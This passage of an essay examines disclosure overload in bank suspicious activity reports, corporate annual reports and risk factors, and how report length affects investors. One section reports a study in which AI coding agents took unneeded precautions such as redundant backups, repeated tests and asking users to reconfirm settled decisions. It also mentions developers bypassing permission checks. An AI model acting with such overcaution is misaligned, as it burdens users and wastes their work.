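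The model also leaves out that investigators can avoid useless reports by searching. They searched FinCEN's data about 64 million times during the year. Someone who looks up a suspect by name is hardly bothered by a million reports about other people. Useless reports do more harm to someone who has to read them one after another to find out whom to suspect.

US regulators have nevertheless begun to reduce the pressure to file. In October 2025 they confirmed that a bank need not document a decision not to file a report, according to the text published by the NCUA (2025), which supervises credit unions. Requiring a written justification encourages filing even when nobody is ever fined, because it adds to the cost of not filing. If a report costs $100 and a memo explaining its absence costs $60, filing costs only $40 more than not filing, so the bank will file on weaker suspicions. In announcing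 the guidance, FinCEN (2025) quoted a Treasury official who said the department wanted to "de-prioritize low-value activity".

In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger change, which has not yet been adopted. It would judge banks' programmes by how well they work and how useful their information is to investigators, instead of by "mere technical compliance". The law firm Pillsbury explains that FinCEN would generally take significant supervisory action only over significant or systemic failures. The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule in July, as Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports. Both proposals would lower the penalty a bank expects for an isolated missed report, much as Takáts recommended. They may also weaken the incentive to look for suspicious transfers at all. In October, Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory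 reform*, described a debate over whether supervision would become smarter or just weaker.

### Small amounts in annual reports

Banks report to the government, but the Court was concerned with what companies tell their shareholders. In *Information Overload*, D'Adduzio (2019) looked for amounts of money too small to matter in the annual reports that US public companies file on Form 10-K. A program extracted every dollar figure from 45,544 reports by non-financial companies for the years 1997 to 2014. D'Adduzio classed a figure as immaterial if it fell below a cut-off of the kind that auditors use: 0.5% of the company's total assets, 5% of its net income or 1% of its sales. For a company with $1 billion in assets, the first cut-off is $5 million.

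Under the asset-based cut-off, the average report contained 342 immaterial amounts in 1997 and 798 in 2014, which D'Adduzio calculates as a 134% increase. The number of larger amounts also rose, from 559 to 1,000, so the immaterial share of all amounts grew more modestly, from 38% to 44%.

A small amount can still be important. The $12,000 a year that National paid Madison's president was trivial for a company of its size, yet it was part of Northway's case. D'Adduzio's measure would class the payment as immaterial. Researchers can use the measure to compare thousands of reports, but not to identify which figures a reasonable shareholder would have wanted.

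To test whether fear of lawsuits makes companies report more small amounts, D'Adduzio estimated each company's chance of being sued in a given year from its characteristics. Companies reported more small amounts when their own risk of a lawsuit rose, whichever cut-off was used for "small". But among companies in the same industry, after allowing for size, report length and several other differences, those at higher risk reported hardly any more small amounts than the rest.

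Even the clearer result is a small effect. An increase of 2.5 percentage points in the estimated chance of a lawsuit, which is large for this measure, was associated with about 2% more small amounts, or about 16 more in a report that already has 800. Lawsuit risk of this kind can't explain much of the growth since 1997.

A larger jump followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify the accounts personally and sets criminal penalties for misleading reports. The same companies reported about 40% more small amounts afterwards, allowing for changes in their size and other characteristics. This fits the idea that a higher penalty leads to more reporting, but other changes around 2002 could also have contributed, including new disclosure requirements and investors' anxiety after Enron's collapse.

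Managers might also add trivia to hide bad results, but D'Adduzio found no clear sign that companies with less reliable earnings figures reported more small amounts. Managers gave US accounting standard-setters more defensive reasons, such as the risk of a lawsuit or a critical letter from the SEC. They also mentioned having to report omitted disclosures to the company's audit committee as errors. Like a bank's memo about a report it did not file, that requirement makes omitting an item more trouble than disclosing it. Habit probably contributes too, since companies rarely remove an item once it is in the annual report.

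D'Adduzio also checked whether investors seemed more uncertain after reading about many small amounts. The share prices of companies that reported many small amounts tended to swing more over roughly the following year, and the gap between buying and selling prices tended to be larger. These links appeared only with some cut-offs. In a later version of the study, covering 36,655 reports up to 2017, D'Adduzio used the typical size of a company's reported amounts instead of a cut-off. That size fell by 34% relative to the company's assets, and companies at higher risk of a lawsuit again tended to report smaller amounts. D'Adduzio calls the evidence on investor uncertainty "mixed" in *How Material Are Disclosures in Annual Reports?*, a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The study supports the claim about fear of blame better than the claim about readers.

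### Where an agent's caution comes from

If an AI agent deletes a folder without asking, the user loses the folder and usually has to answer for it. A developer whose agent destroys customer records can hardly blame the software when answering to an employer. The user may blame the agent's maker or switch to a competitor's product. If the agent had asked first and the user had said yes, the maker could point to the approval. An approval request can protect the maker the way a suspicious activity report protects a bank. It also burdens the maker very little, because the user spends the time on it.

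Users, however, can push back in a way that FinCEN can't. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the manual setting, then the default, as "purposefully conservative". Some developers responded to that setting by bypassing the permission checks altogether. A company whose customers do this has a reason to ask for their approval less often.

It is hard to know how much fear of blame influenced the original default. Anthropic called the default safe and did not mention liability, and a company that cared only about protecting its users' files might have chosen the same setting. Either way, someone decided in advance that a whole class of actions would need approval, and the requests will continue until someone changes the setting.

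The model inside the agent can also be too cautious, whatever the settings. In *ParanoiaEval*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on programming tasks in two agent products, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They wrote 200 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differed only by one fact, which made a certain precaution unnecessary. For example, the agent could easily regenerate the data it was about to change, or the user had already made a final decision. Each model attempted every task three times, for 9,600 runs in total.

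Even when the task included a fact that made the precaution pointless, the agents took it in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, depending on the model. They made backups nobody needed, repeated tests, added code to guard against impossible errors, or asked the user to confirm a decision again. Only the last of these resembles an approval request, so the percentages measure defensive work in general, not how often agents ask for permission. Including the fact lowered the average rate across all models from 48% of runs to 24%.

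Luo and colleagues also asked 20 experienced developers to rate 800 runs in which the agent had completed the task. The developers would have accepted the work as it was in 38% of the runs with excess precautions and 78% of the runs without them. Of the runs with excess precautions, 93% still passed the automatic check, so a test that only checks whether the task got done would miss nearly all of them. More capable models didn't take fewer excess precautions. Claude Opus 5 took the most, and it completed more tasks than any other Claude model.

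Training may be the cause. Luo and colleagues suggest that models learn to be thorough and check their own work, then keep going after it stops helping. They cite a 2025 post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who suspected that reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards and penalties, had left models "mortally terrified of exceptions", the errors that interrupt a program. If training penalises failed tasks but not wasted steps, the model has much the same lopsided incentive that fines give a bank. However, Luo and colleagues compared finished models and did not vary the training, so this explanation remains a guess.

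A company is cautious because its managers fear a lawsuit, and it may become less cautious if the law changes. Nobody can sue or fine an AI agent. Its caution comes from its training and its maker's settings, so a change in the law would affect it only if the maker changed the training or settings in response.

The experiment by Luo and colleagues is also a rough test of whether agents' caution resembles fear of blame. When the task said that the user had accepted a risk, agents took the precaution in 19% of runs instead of 54%. An employee who feared blame might relax in the same way. Such an employee would probably also skip a check if another person or program was already responsible for it, such as an automatic system that runs the tests. But when the task said this, agents repeated the check almost as often, in 20.9% of runs instead of 21.8%, though the rate was already low and had less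 room to fall.

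## Why are risk factors long and generic, and do investors learn from them?

The risk factors in annual reports are a good place to look for the avalanche that the Court predicted, because companies write them with lawsuits in mind. Most US public companies have had to include a list of risk factors since the SEC (2005) changed its rules. The SEC wanted a "clear and concise summary" in plain English. Paul Atkins, an SEC commissioner at the time and now its chair, recalled in a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, that the commissioners had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night".

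Large companies now write much more about their risks. In *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility*, Kingsley and Jaconi (2026) studied annual reports filed between November 2024 and May 2025 by 427 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. On average, the risk factors ran to 14.3 pages and listed 32 separate risks.

Much of the wording is boilerplate. A company might warn that labour disputes could disrupt its operations, which is true of almost any large employer. The share of workers in a union and the date their contract expires would be more useful. Some companies give such details, according to Deloitte and USC's *Limited adoption of amended SEC risk factor disclosure rules* (2021), but many headings would fit any company.

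### Requests for shorter lists

The SEC has asked for brevity since 1964, when it advised companies selling speculative securities to summarise the main risks in "short, concise paragraphs". In 1982 it made risk factors compulsory for all offerings, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. In 1997 it considered capping the number of risks or pages, but decided against it. The SEC's *Plain English Disclosure* (1998) required plain English in the risk factors of a prospectus, the document a company uses to sell securities. In 2005 the SEC extended risk factors to annual reports and told companies to discuss the "most significant" risks.

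The lists had grown so long and generic that the SEC (2020) changed the rule again. Companies must now disclose "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones. They must group the risks under headings and put any that could apply to every company at the end. If the section is longer than 15 pages, they must add a summary of no more than two pages near the front of the report.

The SEC used "material" in the sense of the "would" standard, and in a footnote it repeated the warning about an avalanche of trivial information. It expected the new word to make lists of risk factors more specific and possibly shorter. Taken literally, though, replacing "most significant" with "material" seems to lower the threshold, because a company may face 30 risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and only a few of them can be the most significant.

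Some commenters on the proposal doubted that it would shorten risk factor sections. Several said that companies write long lists because they believe length limits their legal exposure. One pointed out that investors also sue over immaterial omissions, so companies may include risks they don't consider material. If so, companies fear the lawsuit itself, which is expensive even if they win, and a new definition does little to reduce that fear.

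Deloitte and USC compared 439 large companies' reports from before and after the change, and found that 79% of the companies had lengthened their risk factor sections. The average rose from about 12 pages to about 13. The new summaries and the pandemic explain part of the increase, but even without the summaries the average was above 12.5. The average number of risks rose slightly, from 30.1 to 30.6. The 15-page limit did influence some companies, since 32 cut a longer section to 15 pages or fewer. But most companies that had to write a summary copied all or most of their risk headings into it, often word for word.

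The new rule took effect during the pandemic, which affected every company, so this comparison can't show how long the lists would have been without the rule. Still, by 2025 the lists had grown by more than another page.

The lists are also slow to change. Companies must update their risk factors in a quarterly report if the risks have changed materially. Kingsley and Jaconi checked the first quarterly reports filed after April 2, 2025, when US tariffs were changing suddenly. Only 94 of the 427 companies had updated their lists, and 81 of those mentioned trade policy. The other 333 may have been right that nothing material had changed for them, or their warnings may have been so broad that no change in trade policy would require an update.

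### The reward for a warning

Companies write long lists of risk factors partly to avoid penalties, but US law also rewards them for warning investors. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbor" that shields companies from some lawsuits over forecasts and other statements about the future. Congress was responding to concerns that lawsuits discouraged managers from sharing useful forecasts. A company gets the full protection if its forecast comes with "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could make the results differ from the forecast.

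Suppose a manufacturer forecasts sales of $500 million but sells only $400 million, and its share price falls. An investor sues, claiming that the managers knew the forecast was too high. If the company had given adequate warnings, the judge can dismiss the claim early without asking what the managers knew. Without such warnings, the company may still win, but the judge can consider what the managers knew, and the company may first have to hand over internal documents at great expense.

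When the company writes its list, it doesn't know which risk will make its forecast wrong. Adding another paragraph takes little effort, and that paragraph might be the one that gets a lawsuit dismissed. Vague wording is attractive because a warning that suppliers may fail to deliver covers every supplier, not just one factory in Ohio.

In a report accompanying the act, members of Congress wrote that boilerplate warnings would not qualify as "meaningful" and that companies should list only important factors. But the act doesn't define "meaningful", so judges have to decide case by case which warnings qualify.

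When the SEC made risk factors compulsory in annual reports in 2005, it noted that many companies already included them voluntarily, in some cases to gain this protection. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that the compulsory list may itself count as the cautionary language that protects a forecast. The list is therefore meant both to inform investors and to protect the company if they sue.

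### What judges and SEC reviewers accept

Long, vague lists are worth writing only if they work as a defence. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate*, tested this on court rulings and on the SEC's reviews of company filings. In the study's 2018 draft, they measured three features of each company's risk factors:

- **Length** is the number of words.
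- **Vagueness** is the scarcity of specific details. Software counted the names of people, organisations and places, along with dates, times, percentages and amounts of money, as a share of all the words.
- **Standardisation** is the share of the text in sentences that rely on three-word phrases common among companies in the same industry.

Standardised text and vague text are often not the same. A sentence that names a particular banking law is specific, even if every bank uses it. The researchers compared the length and vagueness of each company's risk factors with those of the company whose business was most similar, so that a company would not count as wordy just because its industry is risky.

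The court sample consisted of 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015 in which a judge had ruled on whether the company's warnings were adequate. Judges were less likely to reject the warnings when the risk factors were longer or vaguer. An increase in length from the 25th to the 75th percentile reduced the estimated probability of an adverse ruling by 7.6%, and the same increase in vagueness reduced it by 13.7%. (Estimates of this kind are normally in percentage points.) The benefit of vagueness came mainly from leaving out names rather than numbers. Standardised wording made no clear difference.

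The evidence on length weakened when the researchers controlled for the topics each company covered. Long lists may therefore help partly because they mention more kinds of risk. This fits the judges' opinions, in which the most common reason for finding warnings inadequate was that the company had left out a material risk. Some judges also treated length as a good sign, and one described Motorola's risk factors as "extensive and specific, extending beyond eight pages". Another judge approved a company's wording because it was "virtually identical" to wording that an appeals court had accepted.

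The SEC's reviewers responded to different features. They examine each public company's filings at least once every three years and write to companies whose disclosures seem deficient. In a sample of 33,725 annual reports, 1,607 led to a letter about risk factors. Length did not affect the probability of a letter, and vagueness affected it little. Companies that used more of their industry's standard phrases were slightly less likely to receive one. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in the use of these phrases reduced the probability by about 0.5%. If that figure is in percentage points, it is about a tenth of the average probability, which was just under 5%.

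Phrases common to companies in every industry gave no such advantage, so the reviewers did not seem to favour wording that could apply to any company. Each SEC office reviews many companies in the same industry, so its staff may simply notice the reports that look unusual.

Cazier and colleagues read 200 of the SEC's letters. Reviewers asked companies to add a risk in 57 of them and to remove one in only seven, although their most frequent complaint was a lack of specific detail. A company that studies these letters will learn that leaving out a risk is more likely to draw an objection than including a pointless one. Large accounting firms study them. A director at one firm told the researchers that it keeps a database of risk factors and SEC letters, which it can use to estimate whether a client's report will attract a letter.

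These results support the first half of the Court's argument, because they show that a company may gain legally from a longer, vaguer list of risks. But they are correlations, and such lists may also be better in some way that the researchers didn't measure. The court sample includes only companies that investors had already sued, so it can't show whether a long list prevents lawsuits. The study also doesn't show that managers write this way because of the legal advantage.

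### Fear, copying and new chief executives

Marwaha (2023), in *Essays on Risk Factor Disclosures*, tested whether companies respond to the threat of lawsuits. The study used the political make-up of the regional appeals courts rather than simply comparing companies with high and low legal risk, because a company that is likely to be sued may also have more to warn about. Earlier research had treated judges appointed by Democratic presidents as less friendly to business, so a company's legal risk rises when more of them sit on its court, regardless of what is happening in the company.

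When this risk rose, companies wrote more complex risk factors, as measured by features such as sentence length and word variety. The effect was stronger for companies with bad news. This is better evidence that fear changes what companies write, although a complicated sentence may still describe an important risk.

Companies also copy one another. Law professors Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard examined what 3,000 companies wrote about the risks of Covid-19 between 2020 and 2023. According to the law firm Allen Matkins, they found widespread "follow the leader" copying of the earliest warnings. A company might copy because wording others have used seems safer, or because it is less work. Copying would make the lists generic even if nobody feared a lawsuit.

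Managers also have some influence on risk factors. Marwaha found that risk factors changed and became more negative in years when a company appointed a new chief executive, and did so to the same extent whether the company's legal risk was high or low. New chief executives may be more worried than their predecessors, or they may want to lower expectations. Investors did not seem to learn anything from the changes.

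### What investors learn

Investors can learn something even from boilerplate, because companies differ in which risks they emphasize. One might spend three pages on its debts, and another three pages on drug trials. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that in the early years of the 2005 rule, riskier companies disclosed more about their risks, and companies wrote more about the kinds of risk they actually faced. The content was also related to how much a company's share price moved with the market and how much it moved on its own.

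Campbell and colleagues also found that investors demanded a higher return from companies that disclosed more risk. Cazier and colleagues treat this as a cost of long lists, which companies accept in exchange for legal protection. But it could equally be a sign that the lists work, since investors who discover that a company is riskier than they thought should pay less for its shares. Similarly, Kravet and Muslu (2013) found that share prices became more volatile after companies lengthened their discussion of risk, but investors might have been confused or might have learned about real dangers.

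Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, offer clearer evidence about wording. They measured specificity by counting names and numbers in the risk factors, a method Cazier and colleagues later adopted. When risk factors were more specific, share prices reacted more strongly to the annual report, and analysts were better able to assess the company's underlying risk. But the details that help analysts are also associated with worse results in court, so companies face a conflict over whether to include them.

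The lists may have become less informative over time. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, whose study Marwaha reviews, found that the prices of shares, options and bonds responded to the content of risk factors before 2008, but much less afterwards. Boilerplate could explain this if it had replaced useful information, but the financial crisis also changed much else about markets. Most of the studies that found the lists informative used few or no reports from after the crisis. Bao and Datta (2014), by contrast, sorted the contents of risk factors into 30 topics and found that 22 were not informative enough to affect investors' perceptions of a company's risk.

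Researchers have often measured risk disclosure by counting words or sentences, which Duke University's *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* (2022) describes as coarse. A confusing section may look informative because it contains many words about risk. Marwaha found that when a company's risk factors were more complex, the gap between buying and selling prices was wider around the filing date, which suggests that some traders knew more than others. The complexity of the section where managers discuss the company's results had no such link.

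All these studies rely on market prices or the work of analysts. They show that someone learns from risk factors, but it may be professionals who search the text with software, while individual shareholders may never read as far as the fourteenth page.

### Risks that had already happened

Vague warnings can mislead even the readers who reach them. "A data breach could harm our business" is true of almost every company, but a reader will probably assume that the company hasn't just had one. According to Deloitte and USC, the SEC took action in August 2021 against an educational services provider that had warned of a possible data breach after one had already occurred.

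Investors made a similar complaint in *Facebook v. Amalgamated Bank*. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that improper access to users' data could harm its reputation and business, but it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained such data. Facebook's share price fell in 2018 after newspapers reported how extensive the misuse was.

Facebook argued that its warning was about future harm to its business, which had not occurred when it wrote the report. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in San Francisco, let this part of the lawsuit proceed. It held that investors could plausibly claim to have been misled, because Facebook had presented improper access to data as a mere possibility. The U.S. Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 but dismissed it later that month without deciding the question, so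 the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands.

The ruling gives companies a reason to be more specific, but it may also make their lists longer. A company could replace "a breach could occur" with a sentence about the breach it has had. But if its lawyers can't tell which past incidents a court will care about, they may advise it to mention every minor one, and the important breach would again be hard to find.

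### Proposals to shorten the lists

In January 2026, Atkins began a review of the SEC's disclosure rules and cited the Court's warning about an "avalanche of trivial information," according to the National Law Review's *SEC Launches Comprehensive Review to Reform Regulation S-K* (2026). The SEC has since proposed changes to other parts of the rules. In May, it proposed letting many more companies use the reduced requirements meant for smaller ones (Regulatory & Compliance, *Disclosure Reform*). Its November proposal on executive pay, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would leave the risk factor rule unchanged.

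In the February speech, Atkins suggested two ways to shorten risk factors. The first is a published list of risks that affect most companies, such as natural disasters and new laws. Companies could refer to this list in their annual reports and describe only their own particular risks. The second is a new safe harbor that would protect a company from liability for failing to mention the effects of a widely publicised event that was likely to affect most companies.

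The shared list would shorten annual reports only if companies trusted it to protect them in court. Otherwise they could keep repeating the same warnings to be safe. The new safe harbor would help by removing the penalty for leaving out risks that everyone faces. But the 1995 act would still reward companies for giving warnings, so a company that publishes forecasts would have a reason to list every risk it can think of, unless judges accepted a reference to the shared list as a meaningful warning.

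## Do longer annual reports make investors decide worse?

Companies have legal reasons to write long reports, but the Court's argument also depends on long reports harming their readers. Annual reports have grown. *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) analyses 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 US companies filed between 1996 and 2013. Over that period, the median report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000. Sentences repeated within the same report took up about 800 words in 1996 and 3,300 in 2013. Names, dates and figures came to make up a smaller share of the text.

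### What filled the extra pages

Dyer and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation to find out what the new text was about. This statistical method groups words into topics by how often they appear in the same documents. For example, reports that contain "actuarial" also tend to contain "retirement", so the method would put both words in a topic about pensions. It treats each report as a mixture of topics. If it assigns 2% of a 50,000-word report to pensions, the researchers count 1,000 words on pensions, wherever in the report they appear.

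People still have to choose the number of topics and name them. Dyer and colleagues chose 150, partly because of a test in which research assistants looked for the intruder among six words, five of which came from one topic. Their answers matched the software's more often with 150 topics than with 200 or 250.

Three topics grew far more than the rest, and each had a new requirement behind it:

| Topic | Growth in median length | New requirement |
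|---|---|---|
| Fair value and impairment (what assets are now worth) | 4,300 words | Accounting standard of 2006 |
| Internal controls (checks against errors and fraud in the accounts) | 2,200 words | Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 |
| Risk factors | 2,100 words | SEC rule of 2005 |

The next topic on the list, customer accounts, grew by fewer than 600 words. The timing also suggests that the requirements caused the growth. Reports contained almost nothing on fair value before 2007, and the text on it grew sharply in 2007 and 2008 as the standard took effect. Text on internal controls reached 3,900 words in 2006 and then fell to about 2,100 after a regulator let auditors combine two reports into one. Dyer and colleagues also looked at 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the United States, which did not have to follow the American rules on internal controls and risk factors. Those reports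 had almost no text on either topic, and the amount did not grow.

This explanation competes with the Court's. A company that adds 2,000 words on internal controls because a rule requires them isn't guarding against a lawsuit for leaving out something trivial, so changing "might" to "would" won't shorten that text. The upward trend also remained after Dyer and colleagues controlled for differences in companies' litigation risk.

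Fear of lawsuits may still have made reports longer. If lawyers everywhere became more cautious at the same time, a comparison based on each company's own risk could miss the effect. Also, a rule sets only the subject, and the company decides how much to write about it. Companies lengthened their reports even when the new requirements were less relevant to them, often with generic wording. In *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, a summary of an earlier draft, Dyer and colleagues mention a common complaint that lawyers tell companies to disclose every related detail, material or not, as protection against lawsuits.

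The arithmetic also leaves some doubt. Growth in the three topics adds up to about 8,600 words, while the median report grew by about 27,000. Both figures can be right, because medians don't add up the way averages do. But if fewer than half of all companies write about a topic, its median length stays near zero however much those companies add. The method could therefore miss growth in material that concerns only some companies, where one might expect to find details of their own business.

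### Slow prices and missing small investors

Several studies have found that investors respond differently to long reports. Miller (2009), in *The Effects of Reporting Complexity on Small and Large Investor Trading*, found that investors traded less around the filing of longer, harder-to-read reports, and traced the drop to small investors. The pattern came from both differences between companies and changes in complexity over time.

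Miller's result is evidence that long reports discourage small investors from trading, but investors who trade less aren't necessarily making worse decisions. Someone who doesn't trade the shares because they can't understand the report may be acting sensibly.

Share prices allow a more direct test. If investors take in a report at once, the share price should move when the company files it and then stop reacting to it. You and Zhang (2008), in *Financial reporting complexity and investor underreaction to 10-K information*, studied 24,269 reports from 1996 to 2005, all from companies worth at least $200 million. They judged how good or bad the news in each report was by how the share price moved over the three days from filing, relative to companies of similar size. Prices kept drifting in the same direction over the next 12 months, and the 20% of shares with the best initial reactions beat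 the 20% with the worst by 10.6 percentage points.

You and Zhang checked whether the drift was related to the report. They repeated the analysis with a three-day price movement that began ten days before filing, and it did not reliably predict later returns. The drift also remained after they allowed for surprises in the company's earnings announcement, which usually comes out weeks before the report.

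They then counted the words in each report, excluding tables, and split the sample at each year's median. Among the longer reports, each 1% of initial price movement was followed by a further 0.78% over the next year. Among the shorter ones, the further movement was 0.21%, too little to distinguish from zero. On these estimates, if a report contains good news and the share price rises by 2% in three days, it will rise by about another 1.6% over the year if the report is long and 0.4% if it is short. An investor who sells on the fourth day misses a gain in both cases, but a larger one if the report is long.

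This is the best evidence here that length goes with worse decisions, since some investors were on the losing side of those trades. But it fits the Court's picture less well than it seems to. In an account of the research by HKUST (2011), a Hong Kong university, You and Zhang suggest that investors struggle with the notes on stock options, deferred taxes and pensions, which take special expertise to understand. A pension note can be among the most important pages in a report. If these notes slow investors down, the cause is their difficulty, and a company could make matters worse by cutting the explanation and keeping the figures.

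### Measuring a report by its file size

Researchers have also tried to measure how hard reports are to read, often with the Fog Index. The index adds the average number of words per sentence to the percentage of words with more than two syllables, then multiplies the sum by 0.4. The result is supposed to be the years of education a reader needs. The median report in Dyer and colleagues' sample scored about 21.

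Loughran and McDonald, in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*, argue that the index makes little sense for company reports because most of the long words it counts are ordinary business words, such as "company", "operations" and "management", which no investor finds hard. They recommend a simpler measure, the size of the computer file a company sends to the SEC. According to Quartz's *The fatter a company's annual report, the shakier its stock price*, they tested it on more than 66,000 filings going back to 1994. After companies submitted larger files, their share prices were more volatile, analysts disagreed more about their future earnings, and earnings surprises were bigger.

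Loughran and McDonald advise the SEC to focus less on style, encourage concise writing, and remind companies that exhaustive disclosure, which may help to avoid lawsuits, also overloads readers. They reject a simple page limit. Their advice is close to the Court's warning, but file size is a very rough measure of how much a reader has to get through, because the file includes exhibits and formatting code as well as the report. File size also doesn't distinguish vital facts from trivia.

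The period over which researchers measure volatility also matters. Belo, Li and colleagues (2016) found that an average company's volatility rose by 0.36% in the two to four weeks after it filed its annual report, then fell by 2.55% over the next six weeks. Both changes were larger for companies with larger files. A big report may confuse investors for a few weeks and then leave them less uncertain than before, in which case a study of only the first weeks would miss the benefit.

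### Complicated companies write long reports

All these studies have difficulty separating the effect of a report's length from the effect of the company's complexity. A bank that trades derivatives in 30 countries will publish a much longer report than a chain of bakeries, and investors will take longer to work out what its news means for the share price. They would probably take just as long if the bank cut its report in half, because the bank itself is hard to understand. A study that compared the two companies would find a slower reaction to the longer report, even if the length hadn't caused the delay.

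Dyer and colleagues' figures suggest that this problem is real. Companies with more lines of business or more debt wrote longer reports. Loss-making companies wrote about 26% more than otherwise similar profitable ones. Investors will disagree about a loss-making company's prospects however well it writes, so the loss may cause some of the volatility after a long report.

Researchers try to address this by comparing companies that are alike in other ways. You and Zhang controlled for company size, age and volatility, and also compared each report with others from the same industry. The gap between long and short reports remained. Loughran and McDonald likewise say that company complexity does not seem to explain their results. But no list of controls captures everything that makes a business hard to follow. In a later review, *Textual Analysis in Finance* (2021), Loughran and McDonald proposed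 complexity as a more appropriate thing to measure than readability.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem because the researcher can change the report without changing the company. In an experiment by Hirst and Hopkins (1998), professional analysts valued a company that was timing the sale of its investments to smooth its profits. Analysts tended to notice this when the relevant figures appeared in a separate statement of income, but tended to miss it when the same figures appeared within a statement of changes in shareholders' equity. You and Zhang cite the experiment as a sign that clear reporting helps analysts use information.

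The analysts in both groups had the same facts, so the experiment tested the placement of information rather than the quantity. It supports the Seventh Circuit's complaint about the footnote on page 69 better than it supports the Supreme Court's concern about an "avalanche of trivial information." It doesn't show whether the analysts would have found the figures in the worse position if they had had less to read.

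### Changes that investors missed

Much of an annual report repeats the previous one. In the median report in Dyer and colleagues' sample, about two-thirds of the words were in sentences that reused a phrase of at least eight words from the year before. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) studies what it means when a company changes its old wording, using software to compare each US company's annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with its earlier ones.

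Companies that changed the wording of their annual reports did worse afterwards. An investor who bought shares in the companies that changed least and bet against those that changed most would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models of risk predict. Changes in the risk factors and in passages about lawsuits were especially informative. Share prices hardly moved when the companies filed the altered reports, but fell later as the bad news came out in other ways.

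Investors therefore had useful information and did not use it. They may have been overloaded and given up looking because the report was so long, or they may simply have been inattentive, in which case they would have ignored a ten-page report too. Cohen and colleagues favour inattention. One reason for it, You and Zhang suggest, is that a company has usually announced its earnings and sales long before it files the report, so many investors treat the filing as a formality.

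Shortening the report would help an overloaded reader but not one who never opens it. You and Zhang's comparison found that investors miss more in long reports than in short ones, as they would if overload were to blame. This suggests that overload is part of the explanation, though the doubt raised by the bank and the bakeries applies here too. Another remedy would leave the length alone but require companies to publish a copy with every change marked, so that readers could skip the two-thirds that is old. Boilerplate would even help, because a new sentence is easy to find when the text around it hasn't changed.

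### Do investors feel overloaded?

Complaints about overload often come from the companies. According to the Journal of Accountancy, US corporations have long worried about the growing complexity of what they must disclose, and many who want simpler reports are concerned about the cost of preparing them. Investors have been less keen to cut disclosures. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts and managers, argued in a 2013 report that investors cared more about the quality of information than its volume.

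Companies and investors both have a stake in how long annual reports are. Companies pay for every page, while investors get the reports free and may find a use for an extra page. Analysts who read reports for a living also have little reason to want reports that anyone could understand. And investors can't complain about facts they overlooked, so a survey may find that they feel well informed even when they have missed something.

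The more serious objection to the Court's argument is that most shareholders don't need to read the report. Analysts and fund managers read it, their trades and recommendations move the share price, and a small investor who buys at that price benefits from their work. On this view, a long report is better than a short one if it contains more useful facts.

Professional readers help, but they also have limits. Plumlee (2003), which You and Zhang also cite, found that analysts took in simple changes in tax law more fully than complicated ones. The price drift that You and Zhang measured also occurred in companies worth at least $200 million, which had plenty of professional readers.

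Nearly all the evidence on long reports is also about trading, while the Court was writing about votes. A few well-informed traders with enough money can correct a share price even if everyone else is confused, but they can't correct a vote, because every share counts the same whether or not its owner has read the proxy statement. Shareholders voting on a merger may therefore be worse off than the price studies suggest, unless they follow the advice of someone who has read the document.

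### Reading by machine

Language models can summarise 50,000 words in moments, but the study that most directly argued that they could settle this question has not held up. *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023) used ChatGPT to summarise company disclosures and reported that the summaries, though far shorter, explained share price reactions better than the originals did. It also proposed a measure of "bloat" and linked bloated disclosures with less efficient prices and larger gaps in knowledge between investors.

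If those results had been sound, they would have been the closest thing to a direct test of the Court's second claim, because they separated the useful part of a document from the padding. But the researchers withdrew the paper in October 2025, after one of them tried to reproduce the key results independently, using the method the paper described, and could not. The paper is therefore no longer evidence about whether summaries help or bloat does harm, although other work still cites it.

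Another weakness of these tests is that a model trained on text written after a report came out may have learned what happened to the company, so its summary may emphasize the facts that later proved important. An investor reading a new report doesn't have that hindsight. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) cites research on this "memorization problem" in economic forecasting.

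Researchers can avoid the problem by studying markets when people lose access to AI. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) cites two examples, Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and ChatGPT's outages. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied the outages and found that share trading declined while ChatGPT was down, particularly in companies with fresh news. Some investors evidently use ChatGPT to digest news. It is harder to tell from trading volume whether it improves their decisions, because investors can be right to stay away, as Miller's small investors may have been.

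Software that reads annual reports may also change what companies write. Blankespoor (2016), cited by Dyer and colleagues, found that companies disclosed more figures after they began tagging their accounts in a machine-readable format. If companies expect software to do the reading, they have less reason to be brief, and shareholders who read without it will face even longer reports.

A summary also needs a threshold for what to include. Software that reduces an 80-page proxy statement to one page must either include the chief executive's new job or leave it out. Like the company, it can omit something important or include something trivial. A shareholder can do better by asking a specific question, such as whether any director or manager gains personally from the merger. The length of the document then hardly matters, as with investigators who search bank reports by name. But the shareholder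 has to think of the question, and disclosure is most valuable when it reveals something nobody thought to ask about.

### Length is not triviality

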